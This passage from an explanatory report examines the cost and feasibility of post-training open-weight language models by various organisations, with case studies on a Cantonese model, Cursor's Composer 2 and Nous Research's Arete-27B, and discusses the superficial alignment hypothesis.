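where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The developer chooses a small *r*, and usually multiplies the correction by a constant. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains 16.8 million numbers. With *r* = 64, the setting that Cheng and colleagues used, *B* and *A* together contain about 524,000, or 3% as many. Only these need gradients and the other stored values.

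A variant called QLoRA also compresses the fixed weights to four bits each. Türkoğlu reports that QLoRA's inventors tuned a 65-billion-parameter model in less than 48 gigabytes of memory, whereas full training at 16 bytes per parameter would take more than 1,000. They did not show that QLoRA matched full fine-tuning at that size. As with preference data, more examples did not guarantee a better result. In their chatbot tests, training on 9,000 conversations worked better than training on 450,000 instructions.

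LoRA saves much less time than memory, because every token still has to pass through the whole network. Training usually takes six operations per parameter for each token. LoRA avoids most of the two that calculate changes to the original weights, so it cuts computation by at most about a third.

LoRA saves even less in reinforcement learning, because the model spends most of the time generating text. Cheng and colleagues used LoRA for the larger model's reinforcement learning because they were short of chips. In the longer of that model's two runs, generating text still took 87% of the time in each step.

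*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) describes a method that trains even less of the model. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small network on top of it to predict which of two answers people prefer. The method works with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, and Feng and Pilanci report that it needs as little as 17.6% of DPO's computation.

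However, Feng and Pilanci state that the small added network calculates a preference between answers but does not change the language model's own probabilities for text. Anyone who runs the language model without it gets the original behaviour. The method is therefore not a full replacement for DPO, which changes the model itself.

### Labels and tests

Türkoğlu points out that OpenAI's computing figures exclude the cost of human labels, which was probably much larger. Suppose that each of the 13,000 written answers took ten minutes, each of the 33,000 rankings took five, and contractors cost $20 an hour. The work would then have taken about 4,900 hours and cost about $98,000, more than nine times the $10,500 for computing. The times and the wage are guesses, but the labels would still have cost more than the computing even if this estimate were five times too high.

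An AI judge costs far less than human labellers. On the same assumptions, ranking the answers to one prompt costs $1.67 in human labour. The AI-judged comparisons for Tülu 3 cost less than four cents per prompt, including the cost of writing the answers. Cheng and colleagues could not afford human preference labels, so they had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash score more than 240,000 answers for each model. Gemini's knowledge of Cantonese limited the quality of those scores, and the team had found no open model that wrote colloquial Cantonese well enough to act as a teacher.

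The team reserved human work for what the models knew least about. They wrote 19 detailed examples on Cantonese usage, such as when to use each of two common words for "thank you". For another 112 questions, people supplied and checked the main point of the answer, and Gemini wrote the rest. A small organisation with unusual rules could likewise spend its experts' time on the cases a general-purpose model would get wrong.

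Testing also takes computing time. After supervised fine-tuning, the larger Cantonese model generated 133 million tokens in one pass through the benchmarks, three quarters as many as its fine-tuning data contained. The total was high partly because a quarter of its answers ran to the length limit. A developer who tests after every stage, or compares several versions, needs this computing time for each test.

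The benchmarks missed the failure that mattered most to the team, which was that the merged models reasoned in the wrong language. The models still did well because a multiple-choice score doesn't show which language a model reasoned in. The team found the problem by giving each version the same eight prompts and reading the full responses. This takes little computing power, but someone on the team has to know the language and decide what to look for.

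### When the later training costs more than the base

Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, has gone much further than most downstream developers. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company turned Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 into a model for software engineering. K2.5 has just over a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor calls it a base model, although the version on Moonshot's download page is a finished assistant.

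Cursor first continued K2.5's pre-training on mostly code, then did a short stage of supervised fine-tuning. In an experiment with a smaller Qwen model, it compared three amounts of continued pre-training, each followed by the same reinforcement learning. The models that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning. Continued pre-training and reinforcement learning therefore have different effects, and a developer who needs a model with deep knowledge of a specialised field may have to pay for both.

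During reinforcement learning, Cursor had the model solve programming tasks in simulated sessions with Cursor's own tool. Most of the reward depended on the quality of the solution, but Cursor also rewarded good coding style and clear communication, and penalised habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. When the model began to put long passages of reasoning into code comments, Cursor could add a reward to discourage this.

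Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 36.0 for K2.5. The gain was much smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public programming test, where Cursor measured 73.7 for Composer 2 and 65.1 for K2.5. Moonshot, however, had reported 73.0 for K2.5 with its own set-up. Most of the benefit may therefore apply to the kind of work Cursor trained for, which is what its customers pay for.

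Cursor has not published the GPU-hours for its continued pre-training or its reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) cites Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, who said that about a quarter of the pre-training came from the base. Taken literally, this means Cursor's continued pre-training alone used about three times as much computation as the pre-training of K2.5, though he may have meant all of the training. For the next version, Composer 2.5, which starts from the same K2.5 checkpoint, Cursor says that 85% of the compute went into "additional training and RL", but doesn't give separate figures for the two.

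If Moonshot trained K2.5 on 17 trillion tokens, as many as Arcee used for Trinity Large, the usual estimate gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. On H100s running at 30% of their top speed and costing $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $6 million. If this is 15% of the total, Cursor's share, the other 85%, comes to about $35 million. This estimate is rough, and the true figure could easily be half or twice that, but it is far more than any post-training stage in Olmo 3 cost.

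At this scale, a free base model saves relatively little. If the base accounts for 15% of the total computation, repeating its final training run would add about 18% to Cursor's bill, though the experiments needed to design it would add more. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computation in total.

Cursor outsourced part of the reinforcement learning to Fireworks AI, which ran the copies of the model that wrote the attempts. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot says Cursor gets access to K2.5 through Fireworks' hosted platform for reinforcement learning, under a commercial agreement. A service like this lets a developer supply the tasks and rewards without building and maintaining all the computing systems itself.

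Reinforcement learning suits such services better than pre-training because the chips that generate the model's attempts do not need fast connections to the chips that update the weights. After each training step, Cursor uploaded only the changes to the weights, a few gigabytes for a trillion-parameter model, and clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded them from ordinary cloud storage. A developer can therefore rent chips wherever they are available, but it still has to pay for all the text the model generates and, for software tasks, for the computers the model works on. Cursor's system can run hundreds of thousands of virtual machines in each cluster.

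An organisation that mainly wants a model to follow its rules, refuse certain requests or write in a particular style can often avoid this expense. If it has suitable examples and comparisons, it can use supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, and can afford many failed attempts. A hundred attempts at preference tuning on Olmo 3 32B would cost about $155,000 in chip rental, less than the $192,000 for Think's final run of reinforcement learning.

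## Who can carry out this work, and who does?

Preference tuning on the smaller Cantonese model took 14 GPU-hours, which would cost about $28 to rent. At that price, the cost of computing would stop almost nobody. But a downstream developer needs five things:

- enough compute for the methods it has chosen
- examples and comparisons that show the behaviour it wants
- staff who can run the training and work out why a run failed
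- a way to test whether the model behaves as intended
- permission to use the base model and the training data.

Some of these problems are easier to solve with money than others. Anyone can rent chips, and a hosted service can handle much of the engineering. An AI judge can compare answers for a few cents per prompt, but someone has to tell it what a good answer looks like for a particular hospital, shop or ministry, and check that the tuned model gives such answers. An outside supplier can rarely do that alone. Permission depends on licences and terms of service, so a developer who lacks it has to negotiate or choose another model.

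Staff can cost far more than chips. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 229 researchers who work with large pre-trained models. The median project had four contributors and lasted 123 days. At the $330,000 a year that Cottier and colleagues assumed for leading developers, four people working full-time for that long would cost about $445,000, some 80 times what the Cantonese team's entire post-training cost in chip rental. Academics earn much less and seldom work on one project full-time, but for a company that has to hire such people, salaries will be the larger expense.

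### Original developers and product companies

The company that pre-trained a model can meet all five requirements most easily. Alibaba owns Qwen's weights, knows what text it trained them on, and already has the chips, staff and tests it used for its own assistants. But it has less reason to serve a small market. About 85 million people speak Cantonese, yet Cheng and colleagues found no open-weight model that could write it colloquially.

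However, a later release from the original developer can reduce the need for an adapted version. When Cheng and colleagues gave several models the same school mathematics problem, Alibaba's own 30-billion-parameter reasoning model worked through it in Cantonese, while the version they had merged with their Cantonese base drifted towards Mandarin wording. One problem is weak evidence, but it illustrates the risk to anyone who adapts a model that its original developer may soon offer something similar for free.

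A product company can observe what its customers are trying to do, an advantage the original developer may lack. Cursor, which turned Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2, also had its own programming tool for the model to practise in, its own benchmark, a commercial agreement covering the base model, and enough money for reinforcement learning on a very large scale. Few companies have all of these. An insurer may know its customers just as well, but it has no equivalent of a software test that shows within seconds whether an answer was right.

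### Firms that sell post-training

Companies without a training team can buy some of this work. Fireworks AI ran part of Cursor's reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab offers Tinker, a service where customers supply their own data and training methods and the company manages the chips. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that all of Tinker's model options had open weights. Applied Compute, a start-up founded by former OpenAI researchers, does more of the work itself, training agents for clients on their internal data.

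These firms can supply compute, staff and experience of failed runs, but the client still has to set the standard the model must meet. Nous Research instead chooses the behaviour itself and publishes the resulting models. Its Hermes models, several of them built on Meta's Llama, follow the user's instructions closely and refuse less than most companies' assistants. A customer who agrees with those choices can download a model instead of having one trained.

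A firm that adapts other companies' models risks having its work made obsolete by the next free release. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model peaks soon after release and lasts about six weeks on average. The median project in the survey by Hao and colleagues lasted almost three times as long. A model can remain useful after interest fades, and a business whose tuned model works well doesn't need to replace it every six weeks. Still, Arcee AI began by adapting models for clients and then spent most of its money on pre-training one of its own.

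### Universities and non-profit groups

Much of what small groups know about post-training comes from a few non-profit or freely published projects. In 2023, a team at Hugging Face made Zephyr from a 7-billion-parameter base model by the French company Mistral. The team fine-tuned it on conversations generated by ChatGPT, then applied DPO to comparisons scored by GPT-4, so nobody had to write or rank answers by hand. The method was cheap and easy to copy, but it was meant to produce a helpful chat model and did little to make it safe.

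In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI made Tülu 3 by training Meta's Llama 3.1 with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It published the data, code and tests, so other groups could repeat the whole process or change one part and measure the effect.

The Allen Institute and Hugging Face both started from a company's base model and used OpenAI's models to judge answers. For their later projects, Olmo 3 and SmolLM, they pre-trained their own base models and described them in full. The Allen Institute no longer needs Meta's permission for its main models, though it still uses other developers' models as teachers.

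Most universities have much less computing power than the Allen Institute. For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked 50 academics at 35 institutions what they could use for a single experiment. They typically had four GPUs for several days. At the upper end, some could use four GPUs for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not combine several machines for one job. A professor at an American liberal arts college had one desktop computer with four gaming GPUs.

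This survey was small, and the researchers spread it by word of mouth and social media in April 2024, but later figures are similar. Hao and colleagues found a median of four GPUs among accepted papers from 2022 to 2024 that gave a number. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers leading conferences on language processing up to 2025. Among the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, 36% used one or two, down from 50% in 2020, just over half used three to eight, and 12% used nine or more.

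The true numbers are probably somewhat higher. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their first authors' own accounts and found that 46% of these authors had used more GPUs than the paper indicated, often for experiments it left out.

Four GPUs are enough for some of the work in the previous section. Most of the compute there is measured in H100-hours, but academics more often have the older A100. In tests by Khandelwal and colleagues, pre-training a model with 1 billion parameters took 18 days on four A100s and 8 days on four H100s. If the same ratio holds for post-training, the jobs would take this long on four A100s.

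| Job | H100-hours | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Cantonese 8B: SFT and DPO | 61 | 34 hours |
| Cantonese 8B: reinforcement learning | 441 | 10 days |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct: reinforcement learning | 5,706 | 4.4 months |
| Olmo 3 32B Think: reinforcement learning | 95,900 | 6 years |

The last two jobs would not fit in the memory of four A100s without LoRA or a similar method. A typical academic can therefore take an 8-billion-parameter model through all the usual stages if nothing goes wrong, but cannot do a long reasoning run on a 32-billion-parameter model.

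Published research is consistent with these limits. Of the papers that Hao and colleagues examined, 36% dealt with post-training and only 13% with pre-training. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) covers 258 papers that needed access to a model's weights. In two thirds of them, researchers fine-tuned a model, and in 8% they continued its pre-training. Nearly 90% had at least one academic author, but academics also publish more than companies do, and the sample favoured widely cited work.

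Some of these projects produced strong results. A group at Ohio State University built a set of chemistry examples and fine-tuned several open models on them, one of which did better than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. Researchers at the University of Virginia and Princeton developed a simpler method of preference tuning, tested it on two open models and claimed that one of the tuned models was the best 8-billion-parameter model at the time.

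Computing power is also unevenly spread among universities. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the most research-intensive American universities accounted for about 71% of users and roughly three quarters of computing time on national research systems between 2014 and 2023. These systems don't help a small college much if its staff have never learned to apply for time on them.

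### Public bodies and language communities

A government can remove the shortage of computing power if it wants to. A Swiss respondent told Khandelwal and colleagues about a national programme that would give the country's universities access to 10,000 H100s. Switzerland's public model, Apertus, comes from that environment. Its weights are open, so others can improve it too, as Djuhera and colleagues did with their preference data.

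The Cantonese project had no comparable programme supporting it. Its four authors worked at two universities, a volunteer group and two small companies. They could borrow chips, but text was much harder to get. According to Cheng and colleagues, projects that adapted models to Japanese and to the languages of Southeast Asia each used about 200 billion tokens. The Cantonese team had 784 million, of which only about 42 million came from Cantonese web pages. It searched thirteen years of web archives and found 477,298 separate Cantonese documents, but only 31,505 passed its quality checks.

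This shortage has social causes. People in Hong Kong usually write formal documents in standard Chinese, which is based on Mandarin, and many have looked down on written Cantonese as informal or vulgar. The longest passages of Cantonese in the training data therefore came from web fiction. A model trained on novels and social media may be able to write dialogue but not a suitable letter from a clinic to a patient.

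Besides text, the usual post-training methods need examples of worked reasoning for the model to imitate and tests that measure writing. The team had neither for Cantonese. Money could pay for some of the missing data, but people who know the language would still have to write or check it.

Projects to build models for particular languages continue even as general models improve. Cheng and colleagues mention efforts in Japan, Southeast Asia and Europe that originally aimed to make models more capable in local languages. Their supporters now talk more about running a moderate-sized model on local machines and keeping its weights, data and use under national or regional control.

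### One person with one GPU

An individual can now tune quite large models. With QLoRA, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory is enough to tune a 65-billion-parameter model. Such a card cost about $4,800 in 2024, according to Khandelwal and colleagues. Individual users as a group came fourth in Hugging Face's ranking of those who made popular new models in 2025.

Individuals usually lack a way to test the result, and readers of their model pages can seldom make up for this. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) compared models on Hugging Face with the models they were derived from. A derived model's description was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models had descriptions that included a note that software had generated them. Someone who downloads one of these models may not learn what data went into it, let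 alone whether it still refuses the requests its parent refused.

Individuals also seem less constrained by needing permission. Laufer and colleagues found that 15% of derived models listed a different licence from their parent, mostly a more permissive one. Changes from Google's Gemma terms, for instance, were most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT. Some developers may have had the right to change the licence, but others probably broke the original terms, either without noticing or because they expected no one to object.

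### Which tasks each group can manage

The groups differ most in the harder tasks. This table is a judgement based on the evidence so far, not a set of measurements.

| Task | Original developer | Product company | Post-training firm | University or non-profit | Public body or language community | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone and instruction following | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly on smaller models |
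| Language and culture | Mainly large languages | For its own markets | With the client's speakers | With fluent staff | Yes, if enough text exists | With fluency, on smaller models |
| Political framing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with little testing |
| Refusal policy | Yes | For its own uses | For the client's uses | Yes, where data exist | For its own uses | A few narrow rules |
| Long agentic tasks | Yes | A few rich ones | With the client's tasks | On a small scale | Rarely | No |
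| Tests for dangerous capabilities | The largest | Rarely | Rarely | Some fields | Specialised state institutes | Public tests only |

Tone is easy to change because a few thousand examples show what the developer wants, and anyone can check the result by reading some replies. Political framing is also easy to change but much harder to test, since people disagree about what a fair answer would be. The Olmo team had to decide what counted as political bias before it could screen its training data for Chinese political values, and a team with other views might have removed different passages.

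A refusal policy has to work on requests the developer did not foresee. Karouzos and colleagues found that good examples from the field in question help most. A school can collect the requests that worry it and write suitable refusals. It is much less able to cover everything a general assistant might be asked, so it would be wise to limit what pupils can use the model for.

Training a model for long agentic tasks, in which it uses tools over many steps, requires environments where it can attempt them and a reliable way to score the outcome. Cursor had both for programming. A university can study the same methods on a small model and short tasks. A city government that wants an agent to handle planning applications would have to build a simulated planning office and decide how to score decisions on which reasonable officials might disagree.

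Tests for dangerous capabilities need specialists who can recognize a dangerous answer. An expert in software attacks can't judge a model's answers about biology. Public benchmarks help, but their questions may have been in the model's training data. Most downstream developers therefore depend on tests that someone else ran on the unmodified model.

### Is the full process only for large laboratories?

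Some people who work with open models argue that only a large laboratory can now take a base model through all of post-training, because the process becomes more complicated every month and the laboratories have built their own software and data for it.

Some evidence supports this view. Experiments made up most of the Allen Institute's post-training costs, and the Cantonese team's models got worse at first even though the team used well-known methods. Cheng and colleagues themselves write that small teams struggle to do supervised fine-tuning or distillation from a teacher model competitively.

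But anyone who follows a published recipe can skip most of the experiments. Repeating only the final post-training runs for Olmo 3 Instruct would cost about $50,000, and the data and code are free. The Cantonese team's post-training would have cost about a tenth as much. The Allen Institute is a smaller laboratory than OpenAI or Alibaba, but it has far more staff and chips than most non-profit groups.

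People who disagree about whether a small organisation can carry out the full process can both be right, because they mean different things by it. A small organisation can take a base model through every stage and get an assistant with the habits it wants. But that assistant is very unlikely to match the best commercial ones at long, difficult tasks, where the laboratories spend most of their money and publish least. This gap is decisive for a company that wants to sell a programming agent, but it hardly matters to a museum that wants polite and accurate answers about its collection.

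Published recipes work best under the conditions in which they were developed, usually in English and with strong teacher models. Small teams can reuse a company's post-training by merging models, but the merged model also inherits the habits of the company's model. Nearly all of the recipes use other developers' models as teachers or judges, so if companies stopped releasing good models, the recipes would remain available but gradually fall behind.

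### How many organisations do it

An organisation that can tune a model may have no reason to do so. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025, each of which had put an AI agent into regular use or an advanced trial with real users. Fourteen teams used models exactly as the developers supplied them. Five used supervised fine-tuning, three of them only for business clients that had suitable data and for whom the benefit justified the cost. One team, which worked on scientific discovery, used models trained with reinforcement learning.

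Seventeen of the 20 teams relied on closed models. The other three used open models for specific reasons, such as rules against sharing sensitive data or a workload that would have made a commercial service too expensive. One of these three teams had fine-tuned a model for maintaining computer infrastructure and ran it on chips its company already owned.

Two teams told Pan and colleagues that existing models already did what they needed. Others said tuning took a lot of work, which they would have to repeat whenever they moved to a newer model. They could change a prompt in minutes and see the effect at once. The need for fast responses was sometimes a reason to tune, though. Three of the four teams whose agents had to respond within a strict time limit had adapted a model's weights.

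The teams did align their agents, but mostly without changing any weights. Agents that dealt with outside clients often had long prompts full of rules. Many teams laid out the steps in advance, limited which tools the agent could use, or let it suggest actions that a person then carried out. In a survey that accompanied the interviews, 68% of agents in use took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

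They also had weak tools for deciding whether tuning would help, which makes it hard to justify paying for it. Fifteen of the 20 evaluated their agents without a fixed set of test questions, relying instead on user feedback, experts or comparisons between live versions. In regulated fields, where suitable public data did not exist, building a test set took months.

The 20 teams are not a representative sample. Pan and colleagues began with large technology companies in their own network, most teams were in the Americas, and the interviews covered only agents. Open models have also improved since then. But a larger survey from May 2026, which SlashData ran with Mozilla, found that developers who used open models were less likely to have them in production than those who used closed models (51% compared with 63%). At large companies the figures were 57% and 73%, so bigger budgets had done little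 to increase the use of open models in production.

In Mozilla's figures, 18% of 1,411 developers named fine-tuning or customisation as a difficulty, fewer than named the cost of computing (27%) or security, privacy and compliance (26%). The low share may mean that tuning has become fairly easy, or that few of them had tried it.

### Counting derived models

There appears to be much more activity on Hugging Face. Laufer and colleagues examined 1.86 million models there and recorded about 191,000 cases of one model being fine-tuned from another. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 derived from Google's models, according to Constellation Research. Developers were adding about 200 Qwen derivatives a day.

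Alibaba claims a much larger number, more than 300,000, in a statement reported by Fortune (2026). The two sides are probably counting different things. In March, Hugging Face had counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 when it included every model its developer had tagged "Qwen".

Even the lower counts include many models that nobody has retrained. Some derivatives are quantised copies, which store the same parameters less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Laufer and colleagues describe the family of Granite 3.1, an IBM language model. Of the 18 models derived directly from it, 13 were quantised copies and five were fine-tuned versions.

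Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads, a better measure of use, with Hugging Face's complete records from June 2020 to August 2025. To reduce the effect of automated systems, they counted each user once a day and, for many comparisons, left out models more than a year old. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in 2022 and earlier to 37% in 2025, while that of users without an organisation rose from 17% to 39%. Universities stayed at about 9%.

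Much of this apparently large transfer of control from companies to individuals has nothing to do with how language models behave. After the image generator Stable Diffusion appeared in 2022, thousands of people published small additions that taught it new artistic styles. Groups that mainly convert other developers' models into convenient formats accounted for another 22% of recent downloads. They make models easier to run and so influence which ones people use, but they do not usually decide how a model answers.

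Longpre and colleagues also recorded the training methods of the most popular models. In 2025, models trained with RLHF made up 4.1% of downloads in that sample and models with instruction fine-tuning 6.5%, compared with 12.2% for quantised models. The first two figures include assistants tuned by their original developers, so downstream preference tuning must account for an even smaller share.

Most derived models also have few users. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads in total. Tens of thousands of people can change a model, but most of them start from one designed by Alibaba, Meta, Mistral, Google or DeepSeek. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* finds that, among derivatives with more than five downloads, a growing share are based on these five companies' models.

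The changes don't always add variety either. Laufer and colleagues found that derived models listed fewer languages than their parents and tended towards English. They saw no comparable movement towards Chinese, despite the growing number of Chinese base models. Some developers may not have listed every language their model still understands. Even so, one would not expect this pattern if language communities were doing most of the adaptation.

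### Ability, incentive and the right to decide

The people who can tune a model well often have less reason to do it than others do. Alibaba could probably make a better Cantonese model than four researchers with borrowed chips, but it may never earn enough from one to justify the work. The researchers wanted the model for their own community. Most of the companies Pan and colleagues interviewed had technical staff and money, but they usually found a prompt good enough.

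Having the ability and incentive to align a model does not give a developer the right to decide for other people. This hardly matters when someone tunes a model for private use, but it matters more when the people affected did not make the choices. For example, one of the 20 agents helps medical staff prepare requests for insurance approval. Staff use it and experts judge its work, but patients face the delay if it makes a mistake.

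A developer could ask patients which answers they prefer, and that would probably improve the model. But the developer would still choose the questions, write the patients' instructions and decide how to combine conflicting preferences, so a minority with strong objections might have little effect. The developer could also add other training data afterwards, or reject the resulting model because it did badly on a test the patients never saw.

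Small technical decisions can matter as much as the raters' choices. The team's rule favouring longer answers helped to produce a model that usually ignores a request for a one-letter answer, which no Cantonese speaker had asked for. The people who supply preferences therefore have much less control than the people who design the training, even if the designers act in good faith.

A public body may have a better claim than a company to decide how a model should behave, particularly if voters can remove the people in charge. But a ministry can also use its control over a model to hide criticism of the government. Whether citizens can see and challenge the rules matters more than who owns the chips. Publishing the data and instructions helps citizens see the rules, and it also lets another group train a different version. Having another version is of little use to a patient, who cannot choose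 which model the hospital runs.

People can gain more control if they hold something the developer needs. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Few other recordings exist, so a company wanting to build a similar model has a reason to ask for permission. Writers of Cantonese web fiction are in a weaker position. Cheng and colleagues took 17% of their training text from 6,819 works of fiction and other creative writing on the web, and writers can do little to influence how a model uses their work once it is online.

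## How far can later tuning change a model, and does the change last?

Developers who tune a model have a lot of control, but they work on a network that has already learned from trillions of tokens. In 2023, the paper *LIMA* proposed that a model gains almost all its knowledge in pre-training, and that later training mainly teaches it what format and style to answer in. Researchers call this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is right, a downstream developer mostly selects among behaviours the base model already has, which would be cheap because it needs little data. But tuning could then add little that is new, and anyone else with the weights could select different behaviours just as cheaply.

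### What "superficial" means

Several findings support the hypothesis. *Represented but misread* notes that a few well-chosen examples, or just a suitable prompt, can get a base model to behave much like its fully tuned version. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites research in which alignment mostly changed the first tokens of a response and the words that mark its style.

The gains from reinforcement learning seem to count against the idea that tuning is superficial. Olmo 3.1 Instruct's score on competition mathematics rose from 8 after supervised fine-tuning to 58 at the end of training, which is hard to call a change of style. A supporter of the idea could reply that the model already knew the individual steps but rarely combined them. The disagreement can't be settled without an exact definition of "superficial".

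*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proposes a definition based on the length of computer programs. The complexity of a task is the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score on it:

C(task) = min { length of *P* : program *P* reaches the target }.

C(task | model) is the same quantity for programs that may use a given model. Under the hypothesis, C(task | model) is far smaller than C(task) for many tasks. Such a program might contain a prompt, a few training examples or a small set of weight changes, so one definition covers kinds of evidence that researchers had previously discussed separately.

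The study estimated these lengths for mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction-following, using three models. Programs of a few kilobytes were enough to adapt a pre-trained model to perform well. In checkpoints saved during training, strong performance was possible after pre-training but often required a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, it required less than a kilobyte, about as much text as a long paragraph.

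The hypothesis holds on this definition, but post-training still matters a great deal because it shortens the required program by a factor of a thousand or more, and most users will never write the longer one. A short program can also be hard to find, just as a safe's combination is short but hard to guess. The changes the Cantonese team wanted may have been small in this sense, yet its models got worse before they got better. The three tasks all measure skill, so the results are limited evidence about values or refusals.

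The evidence on safety training is more mixed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on testing and safety, finds that evidence compatible with shallow alignment in selected models. In some of them, researchers have traced refusals to a few components of the network. But according to the survey, these studies do not show that post-training affects only style, or that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

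Even if tuning only selects, developers can select very different things. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave models situations in which a local custom conflicts with a personal wish. At a dinner in India, for example, a guest who should wait for the host would rather start while the food is hot. The tuned Llama model chose the personal wish much more often than its base version did, and Qwen slightly more often. Tuning shifted DeepSeek and Mistral towards the custom, which Mistral then chose almost every time. Both answers are often reasonable, so there was no correct behaviour for tuning to uncover. The developers' training data had pushed the models towards different priorities, possibly without anyone intending it.

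### Arete-27B

*Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes how Nous Research, the company behind the Hermes models, tried to change the political answers of Qwen3.8-27B, Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter model, with as little training as possible. Asked about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, Qwen often refused, changed the subject or gave the Chinese government's account. Nous calls Qwen "base" in its results, but the model has almost certainly been through post-training, since it refuses questions and has a reasoning mode that users can switch off. Nous was therefore working against choices that Alibaba had already trained in.

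Nous Research trained Arete-27B using only supervised fine-tuning. The teacher was Inkling, the open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab. Nous wanted an open teacher because the terms of closed models restrict distillation, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B*. Nous rejected Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra because of its uneven record on China. Inkling answered 34,878 prompts on seven topics. Nous accepted 29,236 of the answers and trained all of Qwen's language weights on them in two passes, a total of about 52.8 million tokens.

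By the usual estimate, this training took

6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (52.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁸ operations,

or about eight H100-hours at 30% of top speed, which would cost $16. The real bill must have been higher. Nous did not pack short examples together to use the chips efficiently, and the estimate leaves out trial runs and the generation of Inkling's answers. But even a hundred times as much would be only $1,600.

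To measure the effect, Nous wrote 803 prompts on freedom of expression, state ideology, the economy, education, surveillance, democracy and the environment. Each prompt comes with two to four facts from a dated source, such as a statute or a news report. *Arete-27B* (2026), an analysis on the Korean PyTorch community's forum, counts 564 prompts that ask for documented facts and 222 that test whether the model accepts an official interpretation of an event. The other 17 are worded to rule out an evasive answer.

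Grok 4.7, a model from xAI, gave each answer two grades without knowing which model had written it. The factual score runs from 0 to 5 and depends on how many of the required facts the answer states, but it drops to 0 if the answer denies any of them. The second grade records whether the answer adopts the Chinese state's account as its own, either in place of the facts or alongside them. Reporting what the Party says does not count as adopting it. To mark an answer as adopting the account, Grok had to quote the phrase that did so.

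| Model | Average factual score | Answers adopting the state's account |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling (the teacher) | 3.96 | 0.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.22 | 0.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 3.10 | 15% |
| Arete-27B | 2.98 | 0.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.58 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.39 | 16% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.32 | 22% |

The share of answers that adopt the state's account fell from 22% to 0.9%, nearly to the teacher's level, but the factual score rose by 0.66 points, only about 40% of the way to the teacher's score. The change was greatest on freedom of expression, where the share fell from 60% to 1% and the factual score rose from 0.89 to 2.44.

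The whole factual gain came from questions on which Qwen had scored zero because it stated none of the facts, denied one of them or failed to answer. Razzaq reports that the number of answers scoring zero fell from 359 for Qwen to 216 for Arete, the tuned model. The remaining answers averaged about 4.2 points for Qwen and about 4.1 for Arete, so tuning did not add facts to answers that were already informative.

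This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, because a model that knew the facts but had learned not to state them would improve in this way. It does not prove the hypothesis, because Inkling's answers contained many facts about the same seven topics, and Qwen may have learned some of them from the training. Nous did remove prompts that overlapped with the test. Arete still scores zero on 27% of the questions, perhaps because Qwen never knew those facts or because the training was not enough to bring them out.

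Nous found no loss of skill. The score on its own agent test went from 65.77% to 65.60%. On a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 67% to 70%, though Nous takes no credit for the rise. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors* reports the company's strong conclusion that the Chinese bias is a thin layer Alibaba applied late, and that the "values in any open model are only ever one fine-tune away."

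### How much the Arete test can show

Nous made Arete, chose the training topics and wrote the test, so Arete may do worse on political questions that Nous did not think of. Nous published the prompts, grading instructions and training data, so another group can check for this.

Using a model as the judge introduces errors of its own. Grok has to quote a phrase as evidence when it marks an answer as biased, but it can still miss a subtle bias. Nous graded 25 answers by hand and revised the instructions three times where Grok's grades differed from the human ones. Twenty-five answers is a small sample for 803 prompts on subjects as different as surveillance law and environmental policy.

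Nous says it trained the model to "reinforce Western values", but as the Korean analysis points out, the test measures only whether the model states documented facts and whether it repeats the Chinese government's line. A model could pass it and still accept any other government's account without question.

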